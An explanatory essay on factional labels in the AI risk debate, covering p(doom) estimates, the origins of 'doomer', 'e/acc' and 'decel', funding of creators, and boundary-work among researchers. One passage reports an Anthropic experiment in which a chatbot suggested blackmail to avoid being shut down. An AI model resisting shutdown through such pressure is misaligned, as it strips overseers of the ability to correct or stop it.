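# How factional labels shape the debate over AI risk

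## The positions on AI risk and the labels attached to them

Researchers, companies, politicians and the public disagree about what harm artificial intelligence may do, how likely that harm is and what to do about it. Some worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others worry about discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs or the power of a few companies, and some think holding the technology back is the greater danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

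People in the debate over AI risk routinely use factional labels, such as "doomer", "accelerationist" or "effective altruist", to sort one another into camps. People may choose these labels for themselves or get them from others. A single label often implies answers to several questions, although answering one settles little about the others.

### The questions in dispute

People who otherwise agree can be divided over how capable AI will become, and how soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that if development stays on its present path, an AI system will be able to match the researchers at an AI company sometime in 2027. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) explains the fear that such a system could then improve itself faster than people could control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton took a different view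 in an April 2025 essay. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, they expect AI to change society much as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the idea of an impending superintelligence.

Participants often state the likelihood of a catastrophe as a single percentage, which they call p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gathers guesses from well-known AI researchers: 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25%. Such numbers often aren't comparable because they cover different outcomes and periods. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, as putting the chance that AI kills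 all humans within a decade above 10%. He also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose "maybe 20%" is for a single year and includes major wars and other collateral damage as well as death and enslavement.

Concern about AI catastrophe extends well beyond the people who assign it a high probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Across the whole sample, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

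People also disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centers and military AI while executives grow rich. People rank harms this way for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks individual speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, records five speakers who put other threats, such as climate change, nuclear weapons or AI-enabled conflict, above an AI takeover because they find them more credible. Two speakers object that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom, and two that the danger is too far off for present action to affect it. Evidence of fast progress in AI would be directly relevant to the objection about distance but barely relevant to the one about probability.

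Proposals range from banning advanced AI development to speeding it up. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut it down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, calls for aggressive regulation. Many technology investors would rather governments left AI companies largely alone, and accelerationists want AI built as quickly as possible.

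An estimate of the danger does not determine which of these positions to take. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all said the odds of disaster are substantial, and all three run companies that continue to build AI. Justen reports one argument for Anthropic's course, which is that a cautious company at the frontier can do safety research on the most advanced systems, press its rivals to match its standards and warn governments when something goes wrong. Someone who gives the same odds but trusts companies less could conclude that Anthropic should stop.

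### What the labels mean and who accepts them

Some labels describe a belief, such as "someone who thinks AI will probably cause extinction", and stop applying when a person changes their mind. Others refer to a group, and a person can belong to a group while doubting much of what its other members think. Justen counts a set of people as an AI "tribe" only if they see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core assumptions, feel some camaraderie and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or online forums. Many people know Narayanan and Kapoor's view and some share it, but those who do aren't a tribe by this definition, because Justen finds nobody holding conferences or lobbying for it.

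"Doomer" refers, usually with scorn, to someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on the reference site AISafety.info, distinguishes between people who find extinction highly probable and people who find it plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. In arguments about climate change, the word can also mean someone who sees no point in trying, a view few people hold about AI.

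Most people who are called doomers do not use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene around San Francisco, told TechTarget for *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. One exception is Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on the subject and describes himself as "a longtime AI doomer" in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*. The title of a 2026 interview with him, *Living with a 50 pdoom*, refers to his estimate that the probability of doom is 50%.

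*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word treats a conclusion someone has drawn from evidence as a fixed trait of that person. People who still use it reply that "AI safety" now covers many who expect things to turn out well, and that no other short word for the pessimists has caught on.

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a taunt for anyone who wants to slow AI down. It refers only to the policy a person supports, so it can apply to people who fear extinction and to people who worry about higher electricity bills. Few people in either group would call themselves decels.

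An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible. Many accelerationists accept the label, and one movement calls itself "e/acc" (effective accelerationism). Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains that some of its supporters believe AI will save lives and that people today owe faster progress to future generations. The movement's founding texts express a stranger hope, that intelligence will spread to the stars in non-biological form. Justen thinks that fewer people identify as e/acc than did in 2024, and that its outlook has passed to the "Tech Right", the investors and executives who favour the Trump administration and oppose AI regulation.

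"AI safety" and "AI ethics" name research communities, and people in both generally accept the names. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two differ mostly in emphasis. AI safety concentrates on systems powerful enough to rival humanity for control, while AI ethics concentrates on problems with present technology, such as bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Häggström says his own contributions lie mostly on the safety side, but his description is fair, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas likewise describe the two communities as overlapping. The names don't separate the fields cleanly, since what people owe to future generations is an ethical question and a biased medical algorithm is a safety problem for the patient.

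Outside research, people use "safety" even more loosely. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone supports but each speaker defines differently. Critics of doom can also claim the term. The subtitle of the psychologist Steven Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) ends with "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

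Some sceptics doubt that AI will become very capable, while others accept that it will but doubt that it is dangerous. Neither group usually objects to being called sceptics, since doubt is respected in science. "AI risk denier", the phrase in Futrelle's title, is a hostile term for the same people, roughly equivalent to "doomer" for those who worry about AI risk.

Effective altruists chose their own name, which has two senses. Effective altruism (EA) is both a philosophy of using evidence and reason to do the most good and a network of people and funders, some of whom have paid for much of the work on AI safety. A person can agree with the philosophy without joining the network. Justen writes that Anthropic tries to play down its connections to EA, which suggests that the name is now a liability. Part of the reason is opponents such as David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's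 AI adviser and repeatedly attacked effective altruists. Leicht, however, argues in *The devil you know* that AI safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's adversaries.

The newest of these labels is "AI populist", for someone who mainly objects to who controls AI and who profits from it. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, applies it to a mostly progressive camp whose organisations have their own names, such as Guardrails Alliance, so it is more an analyst's category than a name the camp uses for itself. Conservatives also have a populist wing. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes people who fear for workers, families and local communities and want limits on children's access to chatbots or on the construction of data centers.

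### Three people, one word

Suppose a newspaper calls three people doomers. The first, an engineer, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and wants the law to require testing of powerful systems. The second, a researcher, puts it at 95% and wants a ban. The third, a critic, thinks AI is overrated but still expects it to ruin working life and public debate.

| Question | Engineer | Researcher | Critic |
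|---|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become? | Possibly capable enough to be dangerous | Extremely capable | Much less than its makers promise |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | 5% | 95% | Social ruin is likely; a takeover by AI is not |
| Which harms come first? | Unknown | Extinction, most probably | Damage to work and public debate |
| What should governments do? | Require testing | Ban it | Unknown |

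A reader who takes "doomer" to mean someone who expects catastrophe will understand the researcher fairly well. The reader will know how likely she thinks catastrophe is and, by implication, what she thinks AI can become. But the reader won't know that she supports a ban, since someone could agree with her about the odds and still think a ban unenforceable.

The same reader badly misjudges the engineer. The engineer thinks disaster is unlikely, and his 5% estimate is below the range that Altman, Amodei and Musk have given in interviews. Someone with no fear of extinction might support his policy for the ordinary reason that makers should test their products.

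Applied to the critic, the label is misleading about her views on capability and extinction, and tells the reader only that she expects AI to make life worse. Critics with roughly her views tend to avoid the extinction debate. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline", Wennerberg asked why activists against existential risk and opponents of data centers seem so disconnected, and the audience laughed. The researcher shares a label with the critic, but her view of what AI can become is closer to an accelerationist's.

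### A disagreement about technological change

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) classifies people by whether they expect AI to transform society, regardless of whether they think the effects will be good or bad. It therefore puts people who fear advanced AI in the same group as people who long for it. "Transformationalists" believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, is on the horizon and will change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations.

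Transformationalists and skeptics each have a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable. The most ambitious of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that each new technology begins a steeper curve than the one before, so overall progress stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks the change likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic, is as willing as Kurzweil to make long-range forecasts but expects the overall curve to flatten. Strong skeptics such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

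Fisher and Severini trace these differences to three disagreements that they think no study of present AI systems can settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it. The second is how much history to use when projecting a trend. The third is whether innovations will grow faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that increase as an economy becomes more complex. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next easier and progress accelerates without an obvious limit.

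The historical record gives some support to more than one of these views. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which counts against Kurzweil's view. But Modis's own method led him in 2005 to expect internet use to level off at around 72%, and Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising. They conclude that governments should consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as computer scientists. They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because states and companies that believe this race to be first.

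Their argument is strongest for forecasts that reach decades ahead and weakens as the dates come closer. Events will soon show whether the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, and judging it will not require a theory of history. Some of the skeptical claims they relay, such as the claim that AI trained on human behaviour will not surpass it, can also be tested on newer systems. Field's survey suggests a simpler source of disagreement as well. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts, so some may have rejected arguments they had never encountered, though it is also possible that people who dismiss the risk see no reason to read about it.

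### Two camps or six

The main division in American politics is between "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" groups. Transformer, a news outlet that tracks AI money in elections, uses these labels to sort political spending groups. Gage objects that the labels "hide the factions" and distinguishes six. The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants a single federal law to override state laws. AI Safety fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for the leading companies. AI Ethics works on bias and discrimination. AI Populists object to who holds power over the technology. MAGA Populists are the part of Trump's base that distrusts large technology companies and has turned against data centers. Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

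The advantage of distinguishing more than two camps is clearest with "pro-safety", a label that groups AI Safety with the AI Populists. People in AI Safety think the technology itself may be catastrophic, while the AI Populists, as Gage describes them, see its owners as the problem. A company that proved its systems safe would largely satisfy the first group but do little for the second. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage also lists what "safety" means to different factions: extinction risk to AI Safety, bias to AI Ethics, the protection of children to MAGA Populists, and, to the Tech Right, a cover for rules that favour established companies.

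The guide has a point of view. Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, which says it helps progressive organisations use new technology. When Higher Ground Labs announced the institute's launch, it told supporters that the institute would help propel "Democratic groups and the progressive movement forward". Gage wrote the guide for use in political work, describing each faction's beliefs, funders and internal splits, and updated it on 6 November 2026 to show what the factions' spending had achieved in that month's elections. That purpose influences which differences she names separately, though it does not make her descriptions wrong. She also uses different kinds of criteria to define her six categories. AI Safety rests on a belief about technology, MAGA Populists on a party base, and Pragmatists on a way of working. She records disagreements within the categories too,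 such as the one between AI safety purists who want to stop development altogether and those who see Anthropic as the best hope.

Other observers have counted differently. Schneier (2023) counted three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew on about 400,000 posts from some 740 leading Twitter accounts. It used an AI model to summarise each account's views, then grouped the summaries into five clusters, including "High P(doom)ers", "Open Source Democratizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics". None of the five has a populist name, and Gage's six factions don't include one for people who simply doubt that AI will amount to much.

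## How the labels were coined and spread

Analysts such as Gage devise categories to describe the AI debate, but most of the labels people use against one another came from the debate itself or from older ones. These labels have tended to develop in similar stages. Someone coins a word or borrows it from another dispute, and people start to use it for a whole person instead of a single opinion. The word gains an opposite, journalists use the pair to explain a complicated quarrel, and the people being labeled accept, alter or reject the word. The stages can overlap, and a label can fail at any of them.

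### "Doomer" before AI

"Doomer" was in use by 2006 among people who worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to decline. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (6 July 2006), a writer who signed himself Doctor Doom described finding a website that predicted the deaths of billions of people. He fell into despair and "became a doomer". He later decided that the website's case had several flaws, including that it dismissed each alternative to oil separately and never considered using them together. The doomers then called him an "optimist", their word for anyone who did not think collapse was inevitable, though he preferred "realist".

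By then a person could become a "doomer" and recover from it, so the word meant more than a forecast about oil. The opposite label was applied to almost everyone else, however worried they were. Doctor Doom, for example, still thought that production was at or near its peak. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay with a 2006 copyright, describes similar treatment. After he predicted widespread unemployment and hardship but no collapse, hundreds of readers wrote to tell him he was a naive optimist and a "cornucopian", someone who believes in endless plenty. He also noted that many people in the peak oil community "chafe at the label of doomer", although he thought that many of them, himself included, had an apocalyptic bent.

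Newspapers also took up the word "doomer". *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quotes a Toronto Star article about two survivalists that refers to "the high priests of the doomer set".

In September 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began posting a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties who had given up on life. He was one of a set of caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". By 2020 journalists were also writing about "climate doomers". Anyone who applied the word to AI after that was using a term that already suggested gloom and resignation.

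"AI doomers" was in print by 12 April 2023, when ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), a guide to Silicon Valley's factions, gave the group its own heading. Online use is probably older. Borrowing a word is easier than inventing one because readers already partly know what it means, and "doomer" also matched the AI debate's own term, p(doom). Waite (2023), in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, explains "doomer" as a label for people with a high p(doom). That makes it sound like a measurement, but nobody has set a threshold for "high".

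Once a label refers to people, others start to assume those people share a programme. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that slowing AI down to "buy time" is the only policy that "AI Doomers" mostly agree on. One reader replied that most of them would surely also agree on more research into making AI safe. The label's meaning has also loosened. According to *What is an "AI doomer"?*, people occasionally use the term for the view that AI will put artists out of work, or even that AI is doomed to remain weak.

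### "E/acc" and "decel"

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc, or "effective accelerationism". "Accelerationism" was an older term associated with the philosopher Nick Land, and adding "effective" made the name "a jab against EA", according to Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Early reactions were mixed. Several users asked what e/acc was, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the group "absolutely bonkers". Jezos has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke.

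Within two months, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out a doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should speed this process up. Few of those who later adopted the name needed to believe any of that. Asparouhova describes a movement that was surer of what it opposed than of what it wanted, and in an informal Twitter poll its supporters split about evenly between left and right. Critics complained about this vagueness, but it also made the label easy to adopt.

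Its form also helped it spread, because supporters could add "e/acc" to their display names and advertise the movement every time they posted. Technology figures who took up the cause included the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Studio Dirt describes Jezos's account, with some 67,000 followers, as a main channel for the movement's memes. Jezos, who turned out to be the former Google engineer Guillaume Verdon, intended the movement to spread this way. *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reports his view that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

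Accelerationism reached a much larger audience on 16 October 2023, when Andreessen (2023) declared his belief in it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He defined it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He called his side "Techno-Optimists", a friendlier name that needs no explanation, and listed "deceleration" among the manifesto's enemies. He also argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

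The accelerationists took some time to settle on a word for their opponents. In the notes of July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord wrote of "proponents of deceleration" and "AGI alarmists". Bayeslord later tried "apocalyptoids". "Decel" is shorter than "proponents of deceleration" and, unlike "alarmist" or "apocalyptoid", names a person as the opposite of an "accelerationist". It is unclear who first shortened it, but the word was familiar by the time of the manifesto. In 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the reporter said they were a fan of technology but expected to be called a "decel" anyway.

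An opposing label gives a movement a rival, but it also makes the two sides look further apart than they are. The investor Joe Lonsdale has presented e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements", which groups critics of economic growth with people who would welcome growth if they thought AI was safe. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, though they objected to letting fear guide the technology.

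Some people fitted both labels. In August 2023 Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch, wrote in a Twitter post that he was a doomer but also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

### Names that did not catch on

Some people who feared extinction wanted their own name because "AI safety" had become too broad for them. According to ITPro Today, the phrase used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and later came to cover research on AI that might seek power. Yudkowsky came to think it had drifted again, towards respectable, easily funded topics, and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" in its place. The name was in use by 10 May 2023, when Worley (2023), in *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, welcomed the freer discussion that followed the pause letter and hoped people might now also talk about how hard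 the problem was.

Nobody could take the name to mean preventing car crashes or biased software, but it is clumsy and sounds like a joke to anyone who doesn't know its history. It also provides no convenient noun for a person, so journalists who needed one still had only "doomer". Critics of the AI industry have a similar problem with TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies, which most readers would need spelled out.

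A new term made from familiar words can spread quickly. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used "doom trolling" in the New York Times to describe AI leaders' frightening messages about their own technology. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* explained the term to readers within the week. The label is aimed at executives, who until then had more often been called optimists than doomers.

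### Two events in 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 made a loose set of opinions look like a contest. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and anyone in the field who hadn't signed could be asked why. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that a pause was not enough and that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Journalists had to explain quickly who these people were.

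Despite its title, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (31 March 2023) groups worries about AI rather than people. Its five categories are killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security, and one person could share all five worries. The article warns against lumping together all claims that AI is dangerous. One of its two writers comes closer to describing a faction, tracing the most extreme arguments to a small group of people, many of them in the "well-monied subculture" of effective altruism.

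Twelve days later, a guide in ITPro Today sorted people into four groups: AI Safety, AGI Believers, AI Doomers and AI Ethicists. It gave each group's argument, listed its supporters and estimated its influence. The guide warned that the groups were fairly fluid, and its own details support this. It listed Altman's company among the AGI Believers, yet he had recently tweeted that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. It mentioned Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and social media critic, under AI Safety, but Techdirt mocked his warnings under a harsher label in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

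On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Because the board had explained so little, commentators looked to ideology for the reason. On 24 November, Waite described "two tribes fighting for the future of AI". In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Helfrich used "boomers" for people eager for the benefits of advanced AI and wrote that Britain's government seemed to be in thrall to the doomers.

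| Guide | Published | Categories | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | 31 March 2023 | Killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy, national security | What people worry about |
| ITPro Today | 12 April 2023 | AI Safety, AGI Believers, AI Doomers, AI Ethicists | Beliefs, communities and funders |
| Waite | 24 November 2023 | Doomers, accelerationists | Whether to slow AI down or speed it up |
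| Helfrich | November 2023 | Doomers, boomers, and a third view | Hopes and fears about advanced AI |

Four articles are too few to establish a trend, and they were written for different readers. Still, the move from five worries to two tribes makes sense given the events. People signed or rejected the pause letter for many reasons. The fight at OpenAI had two visible sides, those who had removed Altman and those who wanted him back, and a pair of labels for them already existed.

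The labels fitted the people badly. Altman had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who helped remove him, then signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Shear, who served briefly as chief executive before Altman came back, was a self-described doomer but "basically e/acc" on everything else. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the board's original statement had not mentioned ideology either.

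Both November writers knew that dividing people into two camps was too simple. Waite wrote that most people were somewhere in the middle. Helfrich belonged to neither camp. She thought AGI was nowhere near and that regulators should concentrate on present harms, such as bias and the treatment of gig workers. But these qualifications come well down the page, while the two labels are in the headlines, and many more people see a headline than finish an article.

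### What spreads on social media

Research on American politics offers some evidence about why labels for opponents spread easily online. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills, Jost and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, counting words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The effect was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them, so this language mostly reached people who already agreed.

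Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied talk about opponents more directly in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, using about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Each additional word referring to the opposing side raised the odds of sharing by 67%. On average, this effect was nearly seven times as strong as that of moral-emotional words.

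The result for moral-emotional words has met serious criticism. *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) compared Brady's model with a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Across several sets of tweets, Brady's model predicted sharing no better than the absurd one. In a very large sample, almost anything can correlate with retweets. Brady and Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis of 27 studies, which still found a smaller effect, a little over 10% per word.

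Even if both effects are real, neither study shows that the words caused the sharing. A post about an opponent may also be about a scandal that people would have shared anyway. The posts in Rathje's study came from politicians and news organisations, and none of this research measured labels from the AI debate. "Doomer" and "decel" resemble the words for political opponents because they also let a writer refer to the other side in a single word. It is reasonable to expect them to spread for similar reasons, but this research doesn't justify applying the 67% figure to them.

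No one appears to have reliably counted how often news or social media have used the AI labels over time. *AI discourse analyzed* grouped Twitter accounts by their views rather than counting labels. A simple word search would be unreliable because "doomer" also refers to climate pessimists and to a style of melancholy music, and "accelerationist" has meanings unrelated to AI. The dates given above show only that a word was in use by a certain day, not how common it was or whether the events of 2023 made it more common.

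### Paying creators to carry the message

Labels and arguments about AI risk once spread mainly through forums, Twitter and the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that by April 2026 AI safety groups were also paying people who already had large audiences. Over the previous decade, the movement's donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, largely on persuading elite institutions. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe.

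ControlAI, a British nonprofit, gave figures that explain the appeal of paid collaborations. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. View counts do not measure how many viewers changed their minds or would have watched the same creator on any other subject.

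Creators have their own reasons to choose dramatic words. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. After the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This fits the research on emotional language, but a single video with no comparison is weak evidence for it.

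The creators do not necessarily join the camp that pays them. Hank Green, whose channel ran the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Some of the sponsored videos never mention extinction. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, advised the fellows to drop the movement's technical vocabulary because outsiders would not understand it. Such videos could bring arguments about AI risk to people who have never heard of doomers or accelerationists.

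Funding can also make the camps more visible. Political groups backed by AI companies and investors already call the AI safety community "doomers", and the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" makes its funding part of the accusation. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

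## How researchers use labels to mark off legitimate science

"Doomer" and "decel" circulate mostly among journalists, investors and people who post online. Researchers use different labels for one another, and many concern whether a piece of work is science at all, such as "speculative", "hype" and "non-technical". These labels can affect who gets a grant, a university post or a meeting with a minister. Sociologists were studying this kind of language long before the current dispute over AI.

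### Gieryn's account of boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked instead how scientists draw the line in practice. Someone has to decide that schools will teach chemistry but not alchemy, or that the US National Science Foundation will fund physicists but not psychics. Gieryn called it "boundary-work" when scientists publicly attribute selected qualities to science to set it apart from another activity.

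One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century. British scientists then had few posts and little money, and they competed with the Church and with engineers for public respect. The Church had great influence over education, and during epidemics the government asked it to call national days of prayer. Engineers had produced steam engines and telegraphs, and many people believed they had done so without help from scientists.

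Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church. In a controversy that began in 1872, he encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for a single hospital and compare its death rates before and after. Nobody carried it out. But when he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical, because it sought the principles behind the facts, while a brewer had learned only "the conditions, not the reasons, of success". He also said science needed no practical use, because it was valuable as culture, like Homer's *Iliad*.

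Tyndall emphasised whichever quality of science his rival seemed to lack, the empirical or the theoretical. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is both. Gieryn thinks the campaign helped. By 1914 Britain was spending £2 million a year on civil research, though the rise does not show how much the speeches contributed.

A second case comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists believed that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain and that bumps on the skull revealed the organs' sizes. The public regarded George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists and their allies said that his religious and political ambitions corrupted his judgement and that his theories were too vague to test. When measurements by the philosopher William Hamilton contradicted one of these theories, Combe replied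 that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. His critics also said that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain. Combe answered that the specialists had already made their contempt clear, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

Edinburgh University refused Combe a professorship, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Phrenology was wrong, so boundary-work can keep bad science out. But the anatomists' complaint that Combe's theories were vague was a stronger reason to doubt them than their complaint about his religious ambitions, since a man with such ambitions can still be right about the brain.

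Gieryn's third case dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. The Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a conference of optical engineers. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied in a report that university research was "basic" and contributed very little to the problem, so the government should leave it alone. Elsewhere in the report, the panel hinted that this research needed more money, and there it blurred the line between basic and applied science by calling the research essential to American technology.

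Gieryn concluded that scientists use boundary-work in three main ways. They can expand their authority into areas that others claim, as Tyndall did. They can expel rivals by calling them "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur", as the anatomists did. And they can protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for harmful uses of research, as the panel did. Gieryn expected to find the same style in disputes between specialties within science, which are closer to the situation in AI research.

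### Boundary-work in AI research

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have both expanded their authority by broadening the meaning of a word. Calling a biased hiring system "misaligned" makes a central subject of AI ethics an instance of the central problem of AI safety. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that "misalignment" is a euphemism when a biased decision deprives someone of a job. In AI ethics, "existential" can refer to a threat to a particular person or community. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

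Attempts to expel rivals resemble the Edinburgh dispute more closely. Critics have attacked the motives behind AI safety by calling it pseudo-religious, and some have said that all its concerns are rooted in eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report that people have also dismissed the concerns of AI ethics as "pet issues" or as a fight over status. To protect individuals, they withheld some references, including the one for "pet issues", so readers cannot check who wrote it or in what context.

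The critic Paris Marx's phrase "science fictional storyline" implies that fears of an AI apocalypse do not belong in science. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of the literature on existential risk, uses the milder word "speculative". Some of the critics who call p(doom) unscientific work in AI safety themselves. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes people dismissing AI ethics, in turn, because its problems are "non-technical" or "non-grand".

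Researchers also dispute who is qualified to judge AI risk. AI ethics researchers describe AI safety researchers as an insular group, drawn largely from elite universities, that disregards their expertise. AI safety researchers complain that critics dismiss large language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what the models could become.

Some of these labels contain a claim that evidence could settle. "Hype" implies that AI systems can do less than their makers promise, which anyone can test on the next system. The complaint that p(doom) figures lack evidence is a fair challenge to anyone who states one. "Non-technical" is a weaker objection, because interviews with rejected applicants may reveal a fault in a hiring system that its engineers missed. "Pseudo-religious", like the complaint about Combe's ambitions, is more about the people who hold a view than about the view itself.

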